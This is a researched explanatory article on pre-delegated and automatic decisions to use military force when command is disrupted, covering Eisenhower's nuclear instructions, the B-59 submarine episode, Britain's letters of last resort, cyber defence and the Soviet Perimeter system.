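# Pre-delegated and automatic decisions to fire when military command is under attack

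## Why forces decide in advance who may fire when orders stop

Pre-delegation is authority to use force that a government or senior commander grants in advance and that takes effect under stated conditions without a new order. Armed forces use it when they expect an enemy to bomb their headquarters or jam their radios. The practice long predates radio. As Feaver and Geers recount in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a study of advance authority in nuclear and cyber war, governments for centuries sent out commanders, especially naval ones, with instructions for when no message could reach them.

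President Eisenhower's instructions of the 1950s gave advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and Iran's dispersed units fought on advance instructions in 2026. Militaries can now give such authority to machines as well. Some Ukrainian and Russian drones finish an attack after jamming has cut them off from their pilots. This is called automatic response, which is force triggered by a set condition without a new human decision at the time. The trigger condition is the observed state, such as silence from headquarters, that puts the advance authority into effect.

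### From the radar to the launcher

Command and control means the people, procedures and links through which commanders learn what is happening and give orders. In air defence, for example, a ground radar detects a low-flying cruise missile and sends its track to a battle-management system at a headquarters. Software there compares the track with data from other sensors, and the staff establish whether it is hostile. The system computes where an interceptor would have to meet the missile, an officer approves the shot, and the order goes to a launcher within range. This whole sequence may have to fit into 60 to 90 seconds, according to *Resilient tactical communications for air and missile defense in contested environments*, a trade-press article in Military Embedded Systems.

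An enemy can break the chain at nearly every point. The radar's emissions help an enemy locate it. CSIS's *Battle Networks and the Future Force*, a think-tank guide, describes the weaknesses of the communication links. An enemy can intercept or jam radio signals, whether direct or relayed by satellite, and can tamper with a cable along its route or hack the routers and terminals it connects. Laser links resist jamming because their beams are so narrow, but they suit only point-to-point traffic, and bad weather disrupts them.

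An enemy who finds the headquarters itself can also bomb it. A headquarters is one kind of command node, which is any headquarters, relay or data centre that other units depend on for orders. In 2022 Ukrainian forces repeatedly struck Russian troops and command posts at Chornobaivka, an airfield outside Kherson. *The Graveyard of Command Posts*, by three American army officers (Beagle, Slider and Arrol, 2023), treated the episode as a warning to the U.S. Army. The Army's *Lessons Learned from the Ukrainian Territorial Defense Forces* likewise warns that constant drones, artillery and electronic warfare leave the Army's older type of command post vulnerable.

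The American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026 began with the same kind of target. Two days later, General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the attack in the Department of War's briefing *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. He said that cyber and space forces moved first, to disrupt Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond, and that command and control infrastructure was among the initial targets for bombs and missiles. However, *The Four-Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) stresses that cyber operations have only a short time to achieve significant effects once fighting starts. Some communication outages may therefore last only hours, and an instruction written for the permanent loss of headquarters could take effect during an outage that technicians are about to fix.

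An enemy can also disrupt command without cutting communications completely. Phillips, Taylor and Vincent argue in *Fighting Today's Peer/Near-Peer Fight with Today's Technology* that China could defeat centralised American control of air operations by making it too cumbersome. In their account, Chinese hackers would alter data until American operators stopped trusting their own systems, while jamming of satellite links would push units down a prepared list of substitutes, ending with slow high-frequency radio. Because a unit would still have a link, whoever drafts its instructions has to specify how bad the link must be, and for how long, before pre-delegated authority takes effect.

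### Four things a unit can do without orders

A unit that loses contact can hold fire, go home, wait for the link to return, carry on with its last order, or attack new targets on its own judgment.

Holding fire rules out an unauthorised shot, but an enemy who knows the rule can stop the unit from firing by jamming its communications. Returning to base or waiting saves a patrol or an aircraft for later and allows time for repairs, but a battery under attack may not survive the wait, and a ballistic missile in flight cannot turn back. Carrying on keeps the last human decision in force even as the situation changes. Refugees may have replaced the column at the crossroads, or a ceasefire may have begun.

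Only the fourth choice lets a unit deal with events that its commanders never heard about. It also lets the unit decide whom to attack, and the usual legal and technical terms for machines depend on who makes that decision. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further operator action. In practice, orders combine the choices. For example, a commander may tell a battery to shoot at anything that attacks it and otherwise to wait.

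### Officers, rules and software

Advance authority to fire can go to a person, a fixed rule, or a machine that interprets sensor data. These three differ most in what they can detect about a situation nobody planned for.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported five American missiles on their way. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a Union of Concerned Scientists fact sheet, describes how the duty officer responded. Checks showed the satellite was working properly, and procedure required him to report an attack. Instead, he told his commanders it was a false alarm before he could know that. He acted partly on instinct and partly because he thought the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with only five missiles, a consideration his procedure did not include. The warning turned out to have been caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

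People also act on their own fears and interests. Feaver and Geers write that a commander under attack feels pressure to use weapons before losing them, whereas a political leader might accept the loss to keep a war small.

A fixed rule has no interests of its own and gives the same result each time, and leaders and lawyers can read it in peacetime. But it responds only to the conditions its drafters wrote into it. In 1983, a rule of "five missiles reported, satellite healthy, therefore attack" would have launched an attack in response to a false alarm.

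Software that interprets sensor data falls somewhere between the two. It can sort far more material than any staff. Phillips and colleagues mention an airborne camera system that produces 65 trillion pixels of imagery in a ten-hour mission. They want the United States to develop fully autonomous weapons for use when communications links fail. They consider the current American remedy, passing control down to forward headquarters, inadequate because an enemy can cut those off as well. They concede that a system that learns during the war might at first kill more civilians than human planners would. They expect it to do better later, but they base this on a hypothetical curve that no trial has tested.

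Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, takes the opposite side. Johnson argues that automation helps where information is good and the judgment required is fairly predictable, and that neither is true in war against a reacting enemy. Interpreting commanders' intentions, rules of engagement and novel situations all require human judgment in this account. Software has improved a great deal since 2022, which weakens the claim about what machines can do, but the point about information has held up better. A machine that has lost its link is missing the same news as an officer who has lost contact. However well it recognises a tank, it cannot tell that the crew was ordered an hour ago to withdraw.

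### Always and never

Nuclear planners met the underlying problem early. Political leaders, as Feaver and Geers put it, demanded that the weapons always be available, even after a surprise attack, and never go off by accident or without proper authority. This is the always/never dilemma, and most measures that serve one half of it damage the other. (Feaver and Geers add a third demand, for civilian control far stricter than over ordinary weapons, which made the compromise harder still.)

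A permissive action link is a coded lock that lets an officer possess a weapon without being able to use it. The lock prevents unauthorised use, but it also prevents legitimate use if everyone who holds the code dies in the capital. A government can hand out the code beforehand so that the weapon still works after a decapitation, an attack that aims to kill leaders or cut them off from their forces. But an officer with that much power must be able to issue orders that look genuine to everyone further down the chain, and only the officer's integrity then prevents an order that the president never authorised.

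The dilemma is manageable while communication links work, because silence then means the leaders have not decided to fire. During an attack on command, an officer who hears nothing cannot tell whether the president has chosen to wait or is dead. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how the forces should interpret silence. An enemy can prevent retaliation by killing the leaders if the forces take silence as an order to hold fire, but taking it as an order to fire means a broken cable could start a war.

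Governments can revise their decisions about who may fire. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications) uses the common distinction between assertive systems, in which leaders keep control of the weapons, and delegative ones, in which subordinates have authority to use them. It argues that some states may move along the scale between the two as a crisis unfolds, because they cannot risk their forces failing at the worst moment. A foreign observer who has studied only the peacetime arrangement may therefore badly misjudge who can fire in a war.

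### The case for deciding early

The simplest argument for pre-delegation is that it lets the force keep fighting. Feaver and Geers compare it favorably with the American alternatives. The law passes the presidency down a line of officials, many of whom could die in the same attack and few of whom would know the war plans. Passing command down a line that soon reaches military officers might be quicker, but its legality is doubtful, and as communication links failed and recovered, several people could each believe they were in charge. Pre-delegated instructions, by contrast, are the president's own orders, signed in advance. They can be as narrow as the president likes, and the president can take back control once contact returns. They also cost almost nothing compared with a communications network hardened against every conceivable attack.

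The other argument is that deciding in advance who may fire helps deter decapitation. Decapitation is attractive because killing or isolating a few people might idle a whole army, but an attacker who expects local commanders to fire anyway has less to gain from it. This works only if the attacker knows about the arrangement. Feaver and Geers warn that although some publicity helps deterrence, too much helps an enemy find a way around the system.

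Leaders may take longer to decide if they are confident that their forces could still retaliate after an attack. Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, describes a posture built to respond before an attack destroys the missiles, the command system and the president, and argues that an option to delay the response would make everyone safer. Advance authority to fire is one way to make delay tolerable, because a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow anyway has less reason to launch on the first warning.

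These arguments are most persuasive for defensive weapons. An air-defence crew has only about a minute to act, whether or not headquarters answers, and Feaver and Geers judge that an unauthorised defensive shot may do less harm than an unauthorised strike on enemy territory. Authority to attack an enemy's cities needs a much stronger justification than authority to shoot down an incoming missile.

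### Four ways it can go wrong

The first danger is a false trigger. On 24 November 1961 Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, lost contact with the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. An official tried to telephone the air-defence headquarters in Colorado and found that line dead too. Two breakdowns at once seemed so improbable that the command ordered its entire alert force to prepare for take-off. It called off the alert after a bomber circling over Thule made contact with the radar station. The Union of Concerned Scientists attributes both breakdowns to one failed switch in Colorado. The telephone company had wrongly assured the government that backup circuits existed.

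Suppose that each of two communication lines fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both lines will be dead on one day in a million, and an attack begins to look like the more likely explanation. If both lines fail because they share a switch, they go dead together on one day in a thousand, so silence is much weaker evidence of an attack. Any instruction that treats silence as evidence of attack therefore depends on an assumption about how likely the lines are to fail together.

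Forces can also fire at the wrong target in a real emergency. In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, using the automated Aegis combat system, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The Forge, an Australian defence journal, cites the case because Washington called it an accident while Iran's leaders treated it as deliberate. The crew made the decision to fire, so the case is not evidence against machines in particular. The journal separately argues that people who only supervise machines are poor at spotting rare errors, so more of these errors go uncorrected.

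It may also be impossible to stop an attack. The United States and Russia cannot recall their nuclear missiles after launch, and the missiles have no self-destruct mechanism. Even before launch, an order to stop needs the same communications link whose failure triggered the advance authority. In October 2010 a launch centre in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for nearly an hour because of a badly installed circuit card. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, worried more about the centre's lost ability to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch than about whether the missiles could still fire. In theory, the authority to fire returns to the president when communications are restored, but Feaver and Geers expect that to be difficult in a fast-moving crisis.

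Finally, preparations to fire without orders can push the enemy to strike earlier. A government that wants its subordinates ready may have to disperse weapons, release codes and raise alert levels, and to the enemy those steps look like preparations for an attack. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side formally crosses a red line. The argument is plausible, though there has been no nuclear war between such states to test it. It also weakens the claim that pre-delegation deters, because an enemy who gives up on killing the leaders may decide to destroy the launchers first.

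Strategists distinguish two kinds of unwanted escalation. Accidental escalation follows from an act that no responsible authority intended. In August 1940, for example, German bombers hit London by mistake, and Britain replied by bombing Berlin. Inadvertent escalation follows from deliberate acts whose effect on the enemy the actor did not foresee, as when United Nations forces advanced into North Korea in 1950 and China entered the war. Escalation caused by a shot on a false trigger is accidental even if the unit followed its instructions exactly, because the leader who signed them did not intend that shot. If a government deliberately disperses its launchers and thereby frightens an enemy into attacking, the escalation is inadvertent.

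Neither is typical of a crisis. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few wars have begun without policymakers' authorisation. Leaders often hold back after an incident, but they can do so only while they are alive and in touch with their forces. Pre-delegation is meant for cases where leaders are dead or cut off from their forces.

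## American commanders' advance authority to use nuclear weapons

In March 1956 President Eisenhower asked the State and Defense Departments to draft a policy on when commanders could use nuclear weapons without a fresh order from him. Late that year he approved the first and narrowest part, which let air-defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. Broader guidelines followed in May 1957, and in late 1959 he approved instructions to the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command. These dates come from *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), by the National Security Archive, a private research group that petitions for the release of secret government records. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven commanders, all of three- or four-star rank, held such authority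 between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

A commander's authority depended on the target. Without consulting the president, a commander could use nuclear weapons against bombers heading for the United States or submarines about to launch missiles at it. Eisenhower thought this "a very much less serious matter" because the explosions would occur high in the air or at sea, far from cities. If the Soviet Union attacked American forces abroad, the commander first had to make every effort to reach the president, so far as the survival of the command allowed, and could then strike the attacking forces but not Soviet territory. Strategic Air Command could attack the Soviet Union itself only after an attack on the United States. The National Security Archive pieced these rules together from documents released later, including a summary that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser,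 wrote for President Johnson in 1964.

Burr (2001), the Archive analyst who edited the fullest text of the instructions, notes that they did not generally distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks overseas. The drafters excluded minor clashes by listing the attacks that counted, such as a major assault on an area where large American forces were stationed. If Warsaw Pact armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks alone, the European commander could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

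### Who decides that the president is out of reach

The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's version for Strategic Air Command, contains the governing condition. Commanders could act when the "urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or a lawful successor. This covered commanders who could not reach Washington as well as those who could but thought a call would take too long. In both cases the commander judged whether the condition was met, and the only limit the clause placed on that judgment was the word "clearly".

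The rules for retaliation were stricter. Strategic Air Command was to wait for the president's order unless immediate communication between the president and responsible Defense officials had become impossible. But its commander, in Nebraska, was not part of that communication. He could directly observe only that the Joint Chiefs did not answer, which might mean that Washington had been destroyed or that a switch had failed. Strategic Air Command misinterpreted a similar loss of contact during the Thule radar failure in November 1961, while these instructions were in force.

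A commander who lost communications could use the weapons only if a nuclear attack on the United States had "in fact occurred" and he had confirmed it through procedures that the president had approved. The published text omits those procedures, so it is impossible to say how strong this safeguard was. A commander may have needed reports of actual explosions, or may have been allowed to rely on radar tracks and a dead telephone.

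The authority lapsed as soon as anyone could reach the president or a successor. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to warn crewed retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before they reached the target area. Unlike bombers, the missiles just then entering service could not be recalled after launch.

### Misgivings and safeguards

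At a meeting in June 1958, Eisenhower objected that giving the decision to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might force him to delegate more. Over the next year he tightened the wording of the drafts so that no commander would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He also had the deputy defence secretary, Thomas Gates, brief the commanders in person so that they would all understand the instructions the same way. An earlier text, which The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* dates to February 1957, limited commanders to the size and number of weapons they needed against military targets and required an immediate report to the president.

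John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had a different fear. He expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict American weapons on their soil or even try to expel American forces. Eisenhower responded by keeping the instructions secret. Only six or seven top commanders would read them, and each would certify that nobody else had seen them. According to Burr, the instructions' existence did not become public until the early 1980s. The secrecy may have kept the allies calm, but it also removed much of the deterrent value of pre-delegation.

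In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. Eisenhower's conditions allowed strikes on Soviet territory only after an attack had happened. Feaver and Geers report that LeMay believed he had gained this kind of authority in practice, regardless of the written rules.

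Eisenhower also did not want anyone to pass the authority further down, for instance to the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. This restriction seems to have failed in the Pacific. Headquarters in Hawaii regularly lost contact with Washington for part of the day, and its commander, Admiral Harry Felt, reportedly gave similar authority to subordinates who regularly lost contact with Hawaii. Loss of contact was half of the condition for using the authority, so for them that half was routinely met.

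Bundy warned President Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate who faced a large Russian military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in effect through the Berlin and Cuban crises. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, raised the possibility that a commander might mistake one accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. McNamara concluded that only the president should decide how to respond.

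In June 1962, Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons with NATO forces. These locks protect a weapon against thieves, rogue crews or an ally's soldiers. They do much less about the risk that McNamara described, because a commander with advance authority already has the code and can use it while wrongly believing that Washington has been destroyed.

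### What Johnson kept and changed

In March 1964, on McNamara's recommendation, Johnson approved updated instructions that he understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's. That autumn Barry Goldwater, his Republican opponent, raised pre-delegation in the presidential campaign, and Johnson publicly denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement about it, but Johnson never corrected the record.

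The major revision came four years later, under the code name Furtherance. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) record Johnson's advisers telling him on 14 October that the existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. They proposed letting commanders respond against one country rather than both, and on a limited scale, since the attack might be small or accidental. They also wanted a conventional response to a conventional attack. The third change only split the instructions into two documents. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

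These notes weaken a more charitable reading of the earlier instructions. In the 1990s the National Security Archive judged that presidents wanted the instructions partly to keep a clash overseas from turning into a general nuclear war, but warned that the secret details might contain holes. By 1968 there was a very large one: the orders for a missing president prescribed the largest possible response even to an accidental attack. They had remained that way for more than five years after McNamara described that scenario in January 1963. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, could not explain why nobody had changed them sooner.

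The record of later years is incomplete. Feaver and Geers cite a reported plan to revoke some or all of the authority in 1976, while research by Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, indicates that it lasted into the late 1980s. In 1998, unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that parts of it still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). The government has not disclosed whether commanders still have any of this authority.

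### The submarine B-59

No American commander ever used the authority. The closest known case involved a Soviet crew that had a nuclear weapon and was cut off from its commanders, though much of what is commonly repeated about it is poorly supported.

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. On 24 October the Navy issued a procedure in which ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges to signal submarines to surface. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the State Department passed the procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine commanders later said that it never reached them. American deck logs record the practice depth charges. B-59, one of the four submarines, surfaced among its pursuers on the evening of 27 October and did not fire a torpedo.

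The captain's orders are less certain. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was aboard. Arkhipov (1997), in *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, quoted a written instruction that allowed conventional weapons on the navy commander's order or in case of armed attack. The passage he quoted gave no such permission for the nuclear torpedo. However, the Archive reports that the captains also had oral instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. That would be oral pre-delegation with an unusually good trigger condition, because a crew is unlikely to be mistaken about a hole in its own submarine. No witness describes a hole in B-59, so even under the oral rule the captain, Valentin Savitsky, had no authority to fire the nuclear torpedo.

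Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, recounts in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* that the Americans had pounded the submerged boat for about four hours. The temperature inside was 45 to 60 degrees Celsius, and men were fainting in the foul air. According to Orlov, Savitsky could not reach the General Staff and ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo, shouting that "maybe the war has already started up there". Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

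Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines and was not aboard B-59, placed the scene after the submarine had surfaced. In his version, recounted by the National Security Archive (2022), American aircraft and searchlights caught Savitsky on the conning tower. He called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalman and his equipment were blocking the ladder. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. In his own talk, Arkhipov described the aircraft and the blinding lights but did not mention an order to prepare the torpedo or his own part. He did say that a captain might instinctively have dived at the first burst of gunfire and taken it for war.

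In the best-known version, three officers voted on whether to fire. *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba*, a press report from a 2002 conference, says Orlov claimed that firing needed the consent of three men and that two were in favour. Orlov's printed recollections don't mention a vote. In Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024), the historian Sergey Radchenko says the evidence for the whole episode is oral history and not particularly convincing. He had hoped that Russian military files released in 2022 would settle the matter, but they contained nothing about it. He accepts that this is not proof either way.

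Most importantly for pre-delegation, Arkhipov and Orlov agree that the submarine could not count on reaching headquarters and that its crew had trouble telling a signal from an attack. Arkhipov recalled that the crews followed the crisis through snatches of American public radio and learned only after returning home how close war had been. The loss of contact left Savitsky to decide alone and also kept him from receiving the one message that explained the explosions.

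General Issa Pliev, who led the Soviet forces in Cuba, may at first have had authority to use short-range nuclear weapons against an invasion. Radchenko told Meduza that when Khrushchev realised Kennedy was about to announce the blockade, he cabled Pliev not to use any nuclear weapons. Khrushchev could easily withdraw any such authority while he could still reach Pliev by cable, but if the Americans had attacked a day earlier, the order might have arrived too late.

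### Britain's sealed letters

Britain's prime minister decides in advance what submarine commanders should do in a nuclear war, instead of giving them a set of conditions. The decision goes in a handwritten letter, which is kept in a safe on board. Normally nobody reads the letter, and it is destroyed at the end of the tour. Feaver and Geers think this "letter of last resort" solves the problem of publicity, because an enemy can know that the letters exist without learning how to defeat them.

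The British system also divides the decisions differently from Eisenhower's. An American commander had to judge both whether the president was out of reach and whether the circumstances justified nuclear weapons. In Britain, an elected leader can settle the second question in peacetime, including by forbidding retaliation. The submarine's crew still has to decide when to open the safe, with the same poor evidence that any cut-off crew has. But a hidden submarine has time to wait and listen, unlike a bomber base that expects missiles within minutes.

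### Does the nuclear answer suit cyber war?

Feaver and Geers studied this history to see whether military hackers should have similar authority. They argue that time pressure is worse in cyber conflict. A nuclear commander would usually have enough warning to think, but malicious code can do its damage before anyone has gathered evidence. Even an officer with advance authority may be too slow, so they consider some automation of network defense inevitable. They also say that cyber operations typically move at human speed, with many steps at which defenders can catch the intruders. Both claims can hold if the break-in is slow and the damage is quick. In that case, spending on early detection reduces the need for automatic responses.

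Surprise attack is also a risk in cyber conflict, where it makes instructions harder to write. Eisenhower's drafters could list the attacks that would permit a nuclear response, but cyber attacks are harder to list in advance. By 2011 antivirus companies were routinely collecting more than 100,000 samples of malicious code a day, and the most advanced attacks exploit flaws that only the attacker knows. Feaver and Geers infer that cyber instructions may have to be looser than the nuclear ones. They add that political leaders rarely master the technical details, which is a reason to settle the aims with them before a crisis.

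Cyber attacks differ from nuclear attacks in two ways that matter for pre-delegation. First, a ballistic missile can be traced to its source, but a cyber attack may not be. In 2008 malicious code got into the networks of US Central Command, and investigators suspected a foreign intelligence service but never established which one. The Pentagon responded with measures including a worldwide ban on flash drives, but to retaliate it would have needed to identify the culprit. Second, the effects of a cyber attack are often temporary and sometimes reversible. Leaders accepted the dangers of nuclear pre-delegation to avoid losing the ability to retaliate at all, and Feaver and Geers see no comparable loss in a cyber attack.

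They therefore favour advance authority mainly for defence, such as isolating malicious code or discarding hostile traffic. An operator can do this without knowing who sent it, and system administrators already do so without special permission. For a grave attack in progress, the authority would extend first to stopping only the hostile process on the attacking computer, then to shutting the machine down, and in extreme cases to physically destroying it. Each step is more difficult than the last because the attacker may be working through a server that a hospital also uses.

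## The Soviet Perimeter system for retaliation after the leadership is lost

Soviet leaders, like their American counterparts, feared dying before they could order retaliation, but they did not want to give generals the kind of authority that Eisenhower had granted. Blair (2014), a former launch officer, writes that pre-delegation was unthinkable in a political culture that kept control at the top. The Soviets instead built Perimeter, nicknamed Dead Hand, to send launch orders to the surviving missiles after an attack had killed the leadership. It was devised in the 1970s and went on combat duty in 1985, according to a West Hawaii Today (2012) article about Colonel Valery Yarynich, one of its developers.

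Perimeter followed from the Soviet strategy of absorbing an attack and then retaliating, which required some way of giving orders after the explosions. A government commission recommended this strategy in the late 1960s. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that launching on warning looked less attractive because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos and Soviet radars would have detected an attack too late.

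### From the first alarm to the launch order

In peacetime, Soviet missile forces could not physically carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call that probably included the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would use portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases", to send what Podvig calls a preliminary command. The command opened the channels through which a launch order could travel and authorised at least one reserve command post to issue that order itself under certain conditions. Podvig notes that leaders could send the preliminary command fairly readily because it was not a launch order.

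Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes what seems to be the same step. In his account, the General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message from its war room in Moscow to a radio bunker 40 miles to the south. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles.

The reserve post then had to establish that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. It had sensors for detecting the explosions. Witnesses differ slightly on what these measured, but all describe some combination of light, ground tremors, radiation and air pressure. Other devices registered a break in communications with the General Staff. According to Thompson's (2009) Wired article, *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, the equipment would shut down if the links still worked and no further signs of attack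 appeared for some time, since somebody in Moscow was presumably alive to give orders.

If the links had failed, the bunker could send a launch order with the unlock codes through a buried low-frequency antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets would fly over the Soviet missile fields for about half an hour and broadcast the order by radio directly to the missiles, which would then launch without any action by their local crews. Restoring contact with Moscow could therefore stop the process only before the command rockets began transmitting.

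American intelligence watched a test of this last stage on 13 November 1984. A command rocket took off from Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia, and relayed a launch order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan. The SS-18 left its silo 40 minutes after the command rocket took off and flew to a target area in Kamchatka.

The evidence for the rockets is good because American sensors recorded them in flight. There is much less independent evidence of what happened inside the bunker. Blair relied on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details. Podvig takes the reserve post's conditions mainly from a 2003 book by Yarynich. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* (2009), David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* draws largely on the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official who kept detailed notebooks.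 Soviet documents do bear on the dispute over whether the system needed a person at all.

### Whether anyone had to press a button

In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told an American interviewer that sensors would launch Perimeter's command rockets even if every leader had been killed and every nuclear command centre destroyed. Asked whether an earthquake might set the system off, he replied that it was switched off and that the military would activate it only in a crisis. The interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon.

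Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger but that it never entered service. His institute's director and the party secretary for military industry had approved it. Hines and colleagues record Surikov's account that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the general who later told the Americans about it.

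Andrian Danilevich, who had written much of the General Staff's war planning, also said that the military had built the command rockets but rejected automatic launch because it could start a nuclear war by accident. His testimony is not entirely consistent, because earlier in the same interview with Hines and colleagues he had described a missile that went up "in the event of a hit", without mentioning any human role. Katayev told Hines that the automatic version was working by the early 1980s. He said leaders would release a block at the centre, and sensors attached to each command rocket would then trigger the launch.

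The documents support Surikov's and Danilevich's accounts. Podvig reports that Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, to be switched on in a "threatening period". The idea lacked support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way. The timing may explain some of the confusion. Akhromeev took charge of the General Staff in September 1984, about ten weeks before the test, so some witnesses may have remembered a design that was still under consideration when they worked on it. Every step after the bunker was automatic in any version, so a missile officer whose own crews had no part in the launch could reasonably call the whole system automatic.

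Accounts differ on how much the crew in the bunker could decide. In a 2009 interview with Daily Kos, Hoffman described duty officers with a checklist of three conditions: the leaders had switched the system on, nuclear explosions had occurred, and contact with the leadership was gone. Blair mentions only a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures", which suggests that the crew had little to decide. Podvig considers the extent of the crew's freedom unknown. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* likewise treats the degree of automation as unsettled, and points out Perimeter's resemblance to an American system of communications rockets. Danilevich accepted Hines's point that on the American side somebody had to press a button.

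If the Soviet crew could refuse, Perimeter was a form of pre-delegation. It gave the authority to fire to whoever was on shift, whereas Eisenhower had given it to a handful of senior commanders. Thompson writes that the person on shift might have been a high official or a junior officer just out of the academy. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would have done alone in the bunker, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

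Some evidence suggests that Soviet officers did not follow orders blindly. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the rocket forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Podvig, citing Yarynich's book, writes that officers at all but one recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it. But the country was at peace, and those officers were in touch with one another. A Perimeter crew would have had no one to ask, and its own instruments would have been indicating nuclear explosions.

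### Time to wait, or one more way to err

Yarynich defended the system because it gave a frightened leader an alternative to launching. A General Secretary who received an ambiguous warning could switch on Perimeter and wait. Nothing would happen if the warning was false, but retaliation would still follow if it was real and he died. Yarynich told Thompson that this took "unique responsibility" away from politicians and the military.

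Without Perimeter, the leaders had little time to decide whether to launch, according to Korobushin's figures. Satellites could detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, but the Soviet military did not consider an attack confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first explosion. The launch order took 13 seconds to reach the silos, which left the leaders more than ten minutes to choose. Korobushin said the command system was meant for launching within that time.

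How much Perimeter helped depends on what Soviet leaders would have done without it. Podvig believes that Soviet procedures already allowed them to wait for explosions before retaliating. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. On Podvig's view, Perimeter only strengthened an existing habit of waiting. Surikov, however, told Hines that well-informed officials did not trust their forces or communications to survive an attack, and that the real Soviet posture was therefore to strike first. If he was right, the case for Perimeter is much better, because a more survivable way to retaliate removed one of the strongest reasons for striking early.

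Blair stressed the opposite danger, an accidental launch. He thought nobody could know the risk, but that it clearly grew in a crisis, when the leaders would have switched the system on. The early-warning system also produced many false alarms that could have led them to do so. On 13 January 1978, while a party official was visiting a radar site in the Far East, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

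A false alarm of this kind could not fire Perimeter by itself, because the bunker needed signs of real explosions. Podvig considers the danger of the September 1983 satellite alarm somewhat exaggerated, because the most serious step the General Staff could have taken that night was to get the preliminary command sent. That command would have authorised the reserve post to act, but a launch would still have required nuclear explosions and a loss of contact.

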